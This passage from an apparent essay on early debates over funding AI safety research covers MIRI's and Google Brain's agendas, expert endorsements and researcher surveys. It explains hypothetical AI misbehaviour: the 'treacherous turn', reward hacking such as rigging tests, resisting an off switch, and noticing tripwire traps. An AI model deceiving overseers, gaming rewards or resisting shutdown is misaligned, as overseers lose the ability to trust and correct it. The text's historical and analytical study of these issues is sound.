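In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that the expected value stays enormous as long as humanity has some chance of reaching lasting safety. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the same argument in a passage quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, saying that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

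If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls almost to nothing after this century, the 10^-8 reduction is worth about a million lives on Bostrom's cautious figures. If the chance is one in a billion, that possibility adds only a tenth of a life to the 50 that the reduction saves if the risk stays at 20 per cent. As in Matthews's example, the donor has to choose between two very different probabilities, but here 1 per cent is not an outlandish guess. Nuclear arsenals and engineered diseases might become much easier to control, or people might settle other stars, as Beckstead suggested.

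## Whether safety work in the early 2010s was premature

A donor could accept that AI might one day kill everyone and that one person's work might help prevent it, but still think the work should wait. People who called AI safety premature usually meant one of three things. Some thought human-level AI was too far off to matter yet. Some thought nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. Others expected safety research to become so much more useful later that money spent on it early was close to wasted. Someone could hold one view without the others; a person who expected dangerous AI within ten years, for example, might still doubt that anyone knew what to study.

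### How far off human-level AI was

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years. Machine learning could pick out pictures of cats, he wrote, but it did not know what a cat was, could not explain its answers and gave a machine no goals. The Roomba could navigate around furniture and circle over a dirty patch, but it did not know that people existed. Brooks did not expect faster computers to fix this. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as more computing power.

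Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and many of the predictions put the date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, "centuries" was a guess too, and a cautious donor should have given some weight to much earlier dates. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a LessWrong reader who mostly agreed with Brooks called safety research "probably mostly premature" but would not dismiss the possibility of a surprise breakthrough within 25 years.

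Brooks was also answering a fear of evil machines, while the Singularity Institute had warned about indifferent ones. The Institute had in mind something close to a far more capable machine that, like a Roomba, treats a person as one more obstacle.

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the objection its best-known form. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from 2015, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) that Ng was still making the comparison in March of that year.

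Ng thought human-level AI was distant for a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas. He guessed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not really know.

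Settlers on Mars would see their planet filling up and could respond in time. Scott Alexander doubted that people would get the same chance with AI. In *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, which he posted on Slate Star Codex in 2015, he gave three reasons not to leave the problem to a later generation:

- An AI might behave well only while people could still switch it off. If someone told it to cure cancer, it would look for medicines as long as it needed human support, and might choose a much worse method once it did not. Tests on weaker systems would then give false comfort. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".
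- AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, which would leave no time to study the first human-level systems.
- Hard problems take a long time. Philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager without finding a general solution, and the median forecast in a recent survey of AI researchers put human-level AI only 25 years away.

The argument from slow progress needs the fewest assumptions, because it works even if AI improves gradually and never deceives anyone. Alexander was more than 95 per cent sure that AI would eventually become powerful enough for humanity's survival to depend on its goals, but only about 50 per cent sure that useful research was already possible, and about 50 per cent sure that people should therefore start. He still thought the world was spending far too little on AI risk. By his account, the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times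 as much from one fight as everyone had ever spent on it.

### Research on machines nobody had designed

Early in their 2011 call, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed what the Singularity Institute ought to produce. Tallinn wanted tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it started to behave abnormally. Karnofsky thought it was much too early for that, and compared it to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, and perhaps before people had even invented the computer. Tallinn replied that a person with a terminal disease looks for a cure even at a bad time to look, because doing nothing is worse.

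Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who had joined the call, objected that there might be no bomb, that it might look nothing like the one they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that ideas such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply at all to what happened. Karnofsky pictured a group of people who knew nothing about bombs, with a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way. He said such people were unlikely to think of anything the squad could use and should spend their time on other important problems.

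Alexander's readers expressed the same worry with an example from computer security. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, they argued, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so German spies could not read them. Alexander answered that nobody was proposing to write the code for an AI of 2075, and that researchers could start by learning which problems affect broad classes of minds.

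Alexander's main example was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button to stimulate those parts thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Any program that learns from rewards has a similar weakness, because it may find a way to set the reward directly. Alexander remembered hearing of an evolutionary algorithm whose programs had changed their own scores to an absurdly high number. He thought future AI would very likely use rewards or formal decision rules, and that people could therefore study the flaws of both in advance.

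This is a fair answer to the Facebook comparison. Nobody in 1950 could have designed Facebook, but someone might have foreseen that its users would lie about who they were. Preventing them from lying would have been much harder without knowing how the site worked, and donors to AI safety hoped for solutions as well as warnings. A LessWrong reader of MIRI's 2014 research agenda doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before capable machines. The reader thought the two would have to develop together, because even a primitive prototype helps immensely in thinking about safety.

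### Whether to wait

In 2012 one donor, who had last given to a malaria charity, suspected that the Singularity Institute's work would matter little compared with the research people would do once powerful AI was much nearer. Ord largely agreed about the research in his July 2014 analysis, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He called the problem nearsightedness, meaning that someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another danger was greater, that a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought direct research on a specific risk might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

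But some work is worth more if people do it early. Finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. People who train early have longer to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work, though Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to be done in stages, each finished before the next begins. Ord was least sure how much this last consideration mattered. He thought work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable early on, so he favoured doing that work over the next decade and most of the technical research afterwards.

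Ord's analysis weakens Karnofsky's complaint that MIRI's staff seemed to spend too little time on AI. By its own account, MIRI mainly tried to build communities and fields of study from about 2006 to 2012, and turned to technical research in 2013. If Ord was right, MIRI may have made that change too soon.

Waiting can look even better to a donor, because money earns interest. If someone invests $1,000 in 2014 at 3 per cent a year above inflation, it will grow to about $2,100 by 2039. If a dollar of research does ten times as much good by then, the donor who waits achieves 21 times as much. However, an extra dollar does less good in a larger field. If spending on AI safety grows a hundredfold by 2039, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, the donor who gives in 2014 does about five times as much good as the one who waits. The two choices are equal if spending grows 21-fold,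 so the better choice depends on how much other people will add to the field.

Early donations could also help attract those people. Ord conceded that some technical research might be worth doing early for this reason, since it could make the subject respectable to academics and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. The research might also show whether the risk was real.

### MIRI's research agenda

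MIRI published its first technical agenda in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose six topics on which they thought mathematicians could make progress immediately.

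Four of these problems were about reasoning. One was logical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. In standard probability theory, anyone who knows exactly how the contraption works also knows which chute the ball will come out of, but a real reasoner may know every part and still be unable to work out the result. Soares and Fallenstein thought that almost everything a very intelligent machine concluded would involve this kind of uncertainty, and that nobody had a satisfactory theory of it.

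Defenders of starting with theory pointed to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. The analogy has a weakness, because people had known the exact rules of chess for centuries before Shannon wrote, and nobody has such rules for acting in the world.

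The agenda's clearest problem concerned an off switch. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if someone presses a button that shuts it down. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button, the robot's expected score is 8, and disabling the button raises it to 10. Its designers could award 12 points for shutting down, but then the robot would do best by pressing the button itself. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a similar solution, called utility indifference, but Soares and Fallenstein considered it only partly satisfactory. A robot that gains nothing by disabling the button also gains nothing by keeping it working, and might leave it out of any new machine it builds. Soares and Fallenstein used the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction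 without trying to prevent or manipulate it.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that the work might prove irrelevant, like any work done in advance. They asked readers to imagine needing a mature theory of corrigibility in a few decades and finding that the field had made no progress. They also conceded that people might build very capable systems first and understand them later.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

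Eighteen months later Amodei, who had doubted that the Institute's concepts would ever apply, helped write an agenda of his own at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents in machine learning, meaning harm that designers cause unintentionally. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation and was not needed to discuss accidents productively. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems.

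"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route. It might find a way to earn its reward without cleaning. Its owners might be too busy to check most of its work. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might clean an office carpet using methods it had learned in a factory.

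Amodei and colleagues called it "reward hacking" when an AI system earns its reward by cheating. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns points for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Its designers might reward it for using bleach, because it usually uses more when it cleans more, but then it can pour the bleach down the drain. Designers can forbid each trick as they discover it, but Amodei and colleagues thought the tricks had general causes. For example, a robot never sees the whole office it cleans, so its designers have to reward it for what it sees.

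"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested about ten partial defences against AI systems gaming their rewards. Capping the reward would discourage extreme schemes but would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Designers could also use a new version of the tripwire, deliberately leaving a loophole in the reward, monitoring it and stopping the robot if it took advantage. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trap and cheat somewhere else.

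Both agendas cited the same experiment as evidence. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that generates a regular signal, but the result was a radio that picked up the signal from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would never be enough and that people needed a theory. Amodei and colleagues treated it as an example of reward hacking, which they wanted to reproduce in experiments and learn to prevent. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and said it had focused little on modern machine learning.

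By 2016, MIRI was moving closer to mainstream machine learning research. Its second research agenda, by Taylor and others (2016), covered eight areas of machine learning, many of which already interested other researchers in the field. A talk at that year's EA Global conference, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, included harmful side effects among its six main problems.

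### What followed

Human-level AI was much closer than Brooks and Ng believed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, eight years after Brooks's essay. Language models can now explain what a cat is and how it differs from a salamander, and people give them goals that take hours of computer work to achieve. Brooks was more accurate about machines with bodies. In November 2026, Robohub covered a report that still listed them among AI's grand challenges.

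Ng was right that AI needed new ideas, but Google researchers published one of the most important, a type of neural network called the transformer, only two years after his interview. He was also right that programs learn from far more text than people do. Language models still do, but they have become good translators anyway.

The objection that nobody could study an unknown design has held up better. The early ideas that researchers still use most came from people who worked with neural networks:

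| Early idea | Agenda | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human judgements what to reward | *Concrete Problems* | A standard part of training chatbots |
| Reward hacking | *Concrete Problems* | A common fault, as when a model rewarded for passing a program's tests rigs the tests |
| Tripwires | *Concrete Problems* | Testers set traps for models, which sometimes notice |
| Corrigibility and the off switch | MIRI | Researchers test whether models resist being shut down, but have no agreed mathematical solution |
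| Logical uncertainty | MIRI | Little direct use in training language models |

Learning from human judgements had the largest effect. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the reward, so that people would not have to check everything an AI did. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others tested a version of this in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. The method made models better at following instructions and much easier to sell, which gives some support to Matthews's worry that safety research would speed up AI.

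Other researchers have found the list of problems incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five with failures of real systems to find aspects of those failures that such technical frameworks leave out.

The contribution of MIRI's early work is harder to judge. Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying wireheading and the fact that an AI is part of the world it acts on, so they had earlier work to build on. But they might have identified the problem of reward hacking without MIRI, since programmers had for years seen evolutionary algorithms exploit flaws in their objectives.

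MIRI's later statements about its research are mostly pessimistic. In 2020 it reported that research directions it had started in 2017 had "largely failed", though it was still pursuing its separate 2014 agenda. In January 2024 MIRI said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Abram Demski, who lost his job at MIRI, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that it had then closed the team working on the 2014 agenda. By that December, MIRI (2024) expected a catastrophe unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

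Someone who thought the early work was premature could take this as an admission that it was, but MIRI's complaint was that alignment research had gone too slowly, as Alexander had feared it would if people put it off. The skeptic and Alexander could both be right if the subject needed an early start and MIRI started in the wrong place.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, stressing that this was a personal opinion, defended the old team as "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. A critic complained that Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years and then reached the same conclusions about them as about earlier kinds of AI. The employee replied that the kind of AI had never mattered much to the argument, which depends on how powerful a system is and whether anyone can specify its goals. That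 may be a good defence of MIRI's warning about AI, but it is a weaker defence of its research, because the methods people now use to correct an AI's behaviour depend heavily on how the AI was built.

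## What AI experts thought, and the endorsements of 2014–2015

Brooks and Ng explained in public why they weren't worried about AI, but before 2014 most of their colleagues had hardly discussed the risk. A sceptical donor could reason that AI researchers understood the technology better than anyone and would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so many of them would surely speak up if the danger were real. Since few had, the donor could conclude that they probably knew of good counterarguments that nobody had bothered to write down.

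GiveWell's staff already knew the arguments for concern about AI when they began to study catastrophic risks. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), they therefore started by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with those arguments so little.

### When silence is evidence

Experts' silence counts against a danger only if they would probably have spoken up had the danger been real. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and a 90 per cent chance that researchers would say nothing if it were safe. If the chance that they would stay silent about a real danger is 20 per cent, their silence lowers the donor's probability of danger to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 2.4 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent, the donor's probability falls only to 9 per cent.

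The second case was probably closer to the truth. Someone who spent the day improving speech recognition had no professional reason to work out what a machine far more capable than people would do. Researchers also had a reason to avoid the subject, since talk of superintelligence could sound like more hype. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, complained in 2013 that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", referring to the periods when researchers had promised too much and lost their funding. Alexander included the remark in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015). Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern publicly were privately starting to take the issue very seriously, though he was not a neutral witness.

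AI researchers had not been completely silent. In 2008–09 their main association, the AAAI, held a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but agreed that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. This is better evidence than silence, because the panel had considered the question. But the skepticism was about an intelligence explosion, and a machine could become dangerous without one.

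GiveWell also looked for the unwritten counterarguments. Early in 2014 it interviewed Russell and two other senior AI professors, Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell. By August 2015 it had made what it called "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and it found those it came across largely unconvincing. A sceptic could reply that busy scientists had little reason to construct a careful rebuttal for a charity evaluator. Still, anyone who assumed that good counterarguments existed now had to explain why GiveWell had not found any.

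### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The question became much harder to ignore in July 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, which considered how fast a machine might overtake people. In his model, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first, but past a "crossover point" the machine supplies most of it. If the machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty stays the same, and at a constant rate when the difficulty rises in the same proportion. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced transition more likely than a slow one. A single project might then get so far ahead that its machine could achieve the machine's goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

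He combined two claims to explain why the goals would probably be bad ones. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine will not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final one. A machine that runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has reason to acquire resources, to prevent anyone from switching it off and to stop people from changing its goal. It could end up turning the Earth into paperclips without any ill will toward people.

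Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risks of AI, although he found few concrete proposals for policy in the book. He also collected objections to its account of the transition:

- Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. There is no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world.
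- Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies progress faster when people spend more money on them.
- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that AI research might hit a wall as problems became exponentially more complex. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people, he noted, and are not superintelligent.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one machine. They are weaker objections to the two theses about goals, which would still matter if machines took fifty years to overtake people.

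### The endorsements

The public warnings had begun two months before the book. On 1 May 2014, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article in The Independent, prompted by a film about a superintelligent computer. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on, yet that was more or less how the world was responding to AI.

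In August Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Reporters were still repeating the phrase three months later, as in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group led by Tegmark, then held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizing committee included Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought the year before. Participants discussed jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The money and organizational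 support came from Tallinn and two groups he had co-founded, so the hosts were already concerned about AI, but many of the guests had no history of such concern.

The open letter accompanying the conference came out on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and more than 11,000 people eventually signed. The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

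Four days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for this research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them (reposted by Siegel, 2015, in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). On 28 January Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit, agreed with Musk and wrote that he didn't "understand why some people are not concerned".

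About 300 teams applied for grants, asking for nearly $100 million in total. The institute chose 37 projects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that they included a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. The applications showed that researchers would work on AI safety if paid, which mattered to funders, but they are weaker evidence of what the researchers believed.

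### What the endorsements were worth

Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and their opinions were not independent. Gates referred to Musk, Musk referred to the people who had signed the letter, and both had recommended Bostrom's book. Hawking had written his article with Russell. Karnofsky had pointed out in 2011 that several estimates are worth more than one only if they don't all draw on the same material. The three endorsements therefore gave donors little evidence beyond the opinions of Bostrom and Russell.

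The open letter had better-qualified signatories but a much vaguer text, which did not mention extinction or superintelligence. A longer attached document discussed both, among many other subjects, and quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Someone could therefore sign the letter and still think Bostrom was wrong. The signatories included LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who would soon be one of Bostrom's best-known critics.

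GiveWell noticed this problem and argued that the signatures were a reason for concern either way. If the signatories supported research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and someone else should prepare for it. The second half of this argument is reasonable as a claim about neglect, because a problem that no expert has examined may well deserve some money, though it can sound like a refusal to accept any evidence against the danger. Inattention removes a reason for thinking that experts had examined the danger and dismissed it, but it does not make the danger more likely.

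Russell's support mattered most. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, used at some 1,200 universities, and its 2009 edition already discussed the intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, so his concern predated the publicity of 2014. He was also well qualified to make the technical claim behind it, that nobody knew how to write down a goal that would be safe for a very capable machine to pursue. He had no special authority on when such a machine would arrive, and claimed none. When Russell published his own book on the subject five years later, Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that it did more than Bostrom's to prove that top scientists took the problem seriously, partly because Bostrom was a philosopher.

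### "The Myth of AI"

The best-known collection of objections appeared in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas. In *The Myth Of AI*, Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist whose former company had worked on face recognition, objected to what he considered a religion around useful software, not to the techniques themselves. He thought that talk of artificial minds led to broken promises and lost funding every few years, and that it hid the people whose work the software depended on. Translation programs, for example, needed fresh examples every day from millions of human translators, who got nothing for them.

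Lanier imagined a cheap drone that people could print at home and use to kill. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent the drones out, because the drones would be the problem and society would have to find a way to control them. This is convincing if the algorithm is no cleverer than the teenagers, but Bostrom was worried about a machine that would find weapons or allies nobody had thought to control. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Muehlhauser compared Lanier's argument to saying that people rule the planet because of their bodies rather than their intelligence.

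Muehlhauser thought several other contributors had misunderstood the case for concern. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters, and suggested that people were projecting the psychology of aggressive males onto machines. Muehlhauser replied that Pinker had stated the orthogonality thesis, and that a machine with no wish to dominate anyone could still be dangerous. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI relied on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Muehlhauser answered that he and Bostrom didn't, and that they expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did.

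In his reply on Edge, Russell described the danger in mathematical terms. If a machine can adjust a hundred things and its goal depends on only ten of them, it will often push some of the other ninety to extremes while looking for the best result, since nothing in its instructions prevents this. If people care about one of those ninety, they get what they asked for but lose something else they wanted, as King Midas did. Russell thought many of the critics had ignored this argument and answered weak ones about machines waking up with evil intentions, and GiveWell agreed.

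He also wrote that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster was enough to justify concern, even without proof. Donors who distrusted tiny probabilities would have wanted a stronger case.

GiveWell considered the Edge discussion broadly representative of the objections it had seen elsewhere, but the discussion was not a good sample of AI researchers. Of the eighteen people Edge listed as commenting on Lanier's talk, only Brooks and Russell were well known for AI research, and Edge had asked for no more than 500 words from each.

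### Alexander's list

In May 2015 the technology writer Ramez Naam asked what real AI researchers thought and quoted several who were unworried, including Ng and LeCun. Another was Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic (Polhemus 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Bostrom could have agreed with Littman, because his example of a paperclip-making machine does not depend on the machine waking up.

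Alexander thought Naam had picked experts from only one side and answered with a list of his own. It had ten living researchers, among them Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning. He also included Turing and Good. But his criterion was that someone prominent had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", which are different beliefs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, looked forward to machines replacing people. The list shows that eminent researchers took superintelligence seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how many wanted anyone to fund AI safety work.

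One reader compared the people on the list to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, arguing that optimists about a subject are more likely to go into it. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss outsiders as ignorant and insiders as biased, or they would have nobody left to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might be untrustworthy. The bias could also run the other way, because people who think building AI will kill everyone have a good reason to choose another career.

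Alexander also argued that the two sides barely disagreed. LeCun had called the singularity so distant that people could write science fiction about it, but he had also said that even a very unlikely and remote danger called for some thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft whom newspapers often quoted as a sceptic, thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance of disaster was small. As Alexander saw it, both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. They still disagreed about its urgency, which depended mostly on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to react.

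This agreement was of some practical use to a donor in 2015, because so few people were working on the problem that all anyone could do was hire a few more. But a donor could not infer from it whether AI safety deserved priority over malaria nets, because LeCun and Horvitz could support a small research programme as a cheap precaution without thinking a catastrophe at all likely.

### The surveys

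Surveys are a better way than lists of names to estimate what most researchers think. In 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About two thirds of the answers came from two groups who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI. The other two groups were members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed a more ordinary sample, everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. They asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and repeated the survey with a larger group in 2023.

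| Survey | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | 2047 | 5% (median) |

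People who take human-level AI seriously may be more likely to answer such questions, and the effect could be large. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. With 29 replies, that means at least 15 people. If all 71 who did not reply thought the chance was lower, the true share would be only about 15 per cent of the 100, though it would still include some of the most respected people in the field.

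Dafoe and Russell were answering Etzioni, who had just published an article under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat. Etzioni had asked fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", which he treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and only a quarter said it would never happen. But he had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and Russell himself had given the majority's answer. Dafoe and Russell objected that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people could also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni apologized for quoting someone who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said he still differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details.

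The dates in the table deserve little trust. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median answer moved from 45 years away to more than 120, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. As noted on Slate Star Codex, the researchers also put the end of all human jobs some 40 years after the automation of their own, even though they rated their own job the hardest to automate, at about 80 years. They had apparently not thought the matter through, which fits the view that their earlier silence had come from inattention.

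The estimates of harm are just as rough, but they make it hard to believe that experts privately knew the danger was imaginary. In 2016 the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) remarked on how divided the same researchers were over whether this made the problem important to work on. Almost half wanted society to put more effort into AI safety, yet about six in ten thought the problem less valuable to work on at that time than others in the field. Many, then, took the danger seriously but agreed with Ng that it was too early to do much about it.

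By 2023 the expected date had moved 14 years earlier, while the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was unchanged. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In May of that year Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had all signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction, but LeCun did not sign the new statement.

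## Whether effective altruists should lead with AI risk in outreach

Some who most wanted the movement to take AI risk seriously preferred not to mention it to newcomers. In his reply to Matthews on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that existential risk "isn’t the most useful public face for effective altruism", and that everyone, even Yudkowsky, agreed. He asked only that effective altruists let in people who cared about it and treat them with respect.

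Effective altruists who had the same priorities disagreed about how to present them. Some thought AI risk sounded so strange that it would repel newcomers and make it harder to raise money for the poor. Others thought that talking to recruits about malaria nets misled them, because many of the movement's leaders cared more about AI.

Yudkowsky was the bluntest advocate of leading with poverty. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) quotes a 2015 comment in which he said that only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognizable as good. He thought the movement needed something like that because its talk of maximizing good and comparing causes made such a bad impression. Adding AI, he said, would be "just shooting yourself in the foot". In 2013 he had written that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they eventually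 drew people into "the actual plot".

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, was less sure. In 2016 he suggested that a young movement might gain more from people who could examine a weird idea seriously than from people who liked malaria nets. He favoured talking more about moderately strange subjects, such as preventing engineered pandemics. The blogger Ozy Brennan wanted everyone to name the cause they thought best, and complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles full of poverty examples.

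### The pledge debate

Until late 2014, people who joined Giving What We Can promised at least 10 per cent of their income to whichever organizations could most effectively "help people in developing countries". That October, Giving What We Can proposed changing these words to "improve the lives of others". Singer and MacAskill both had books coming out, and the staff feared that "effective altruism" would become a popular phrase without changing anyone's behaviour. They wanted one standard commitment for everyone the books attracted, whatever cause they preferred.

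The new wording mattered less to AI donors than to donors who supported animal charities, which the old pledge excluded. The old pledge covered people in developing countries "now and in the years to come", so a member who sincerely thought that preventing a catastrophe was the best way to help them could already give to MIRI, though few did. According to a comment on *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, MIRI came 42nd of 43 charities ranked by how much the 644 members had given.

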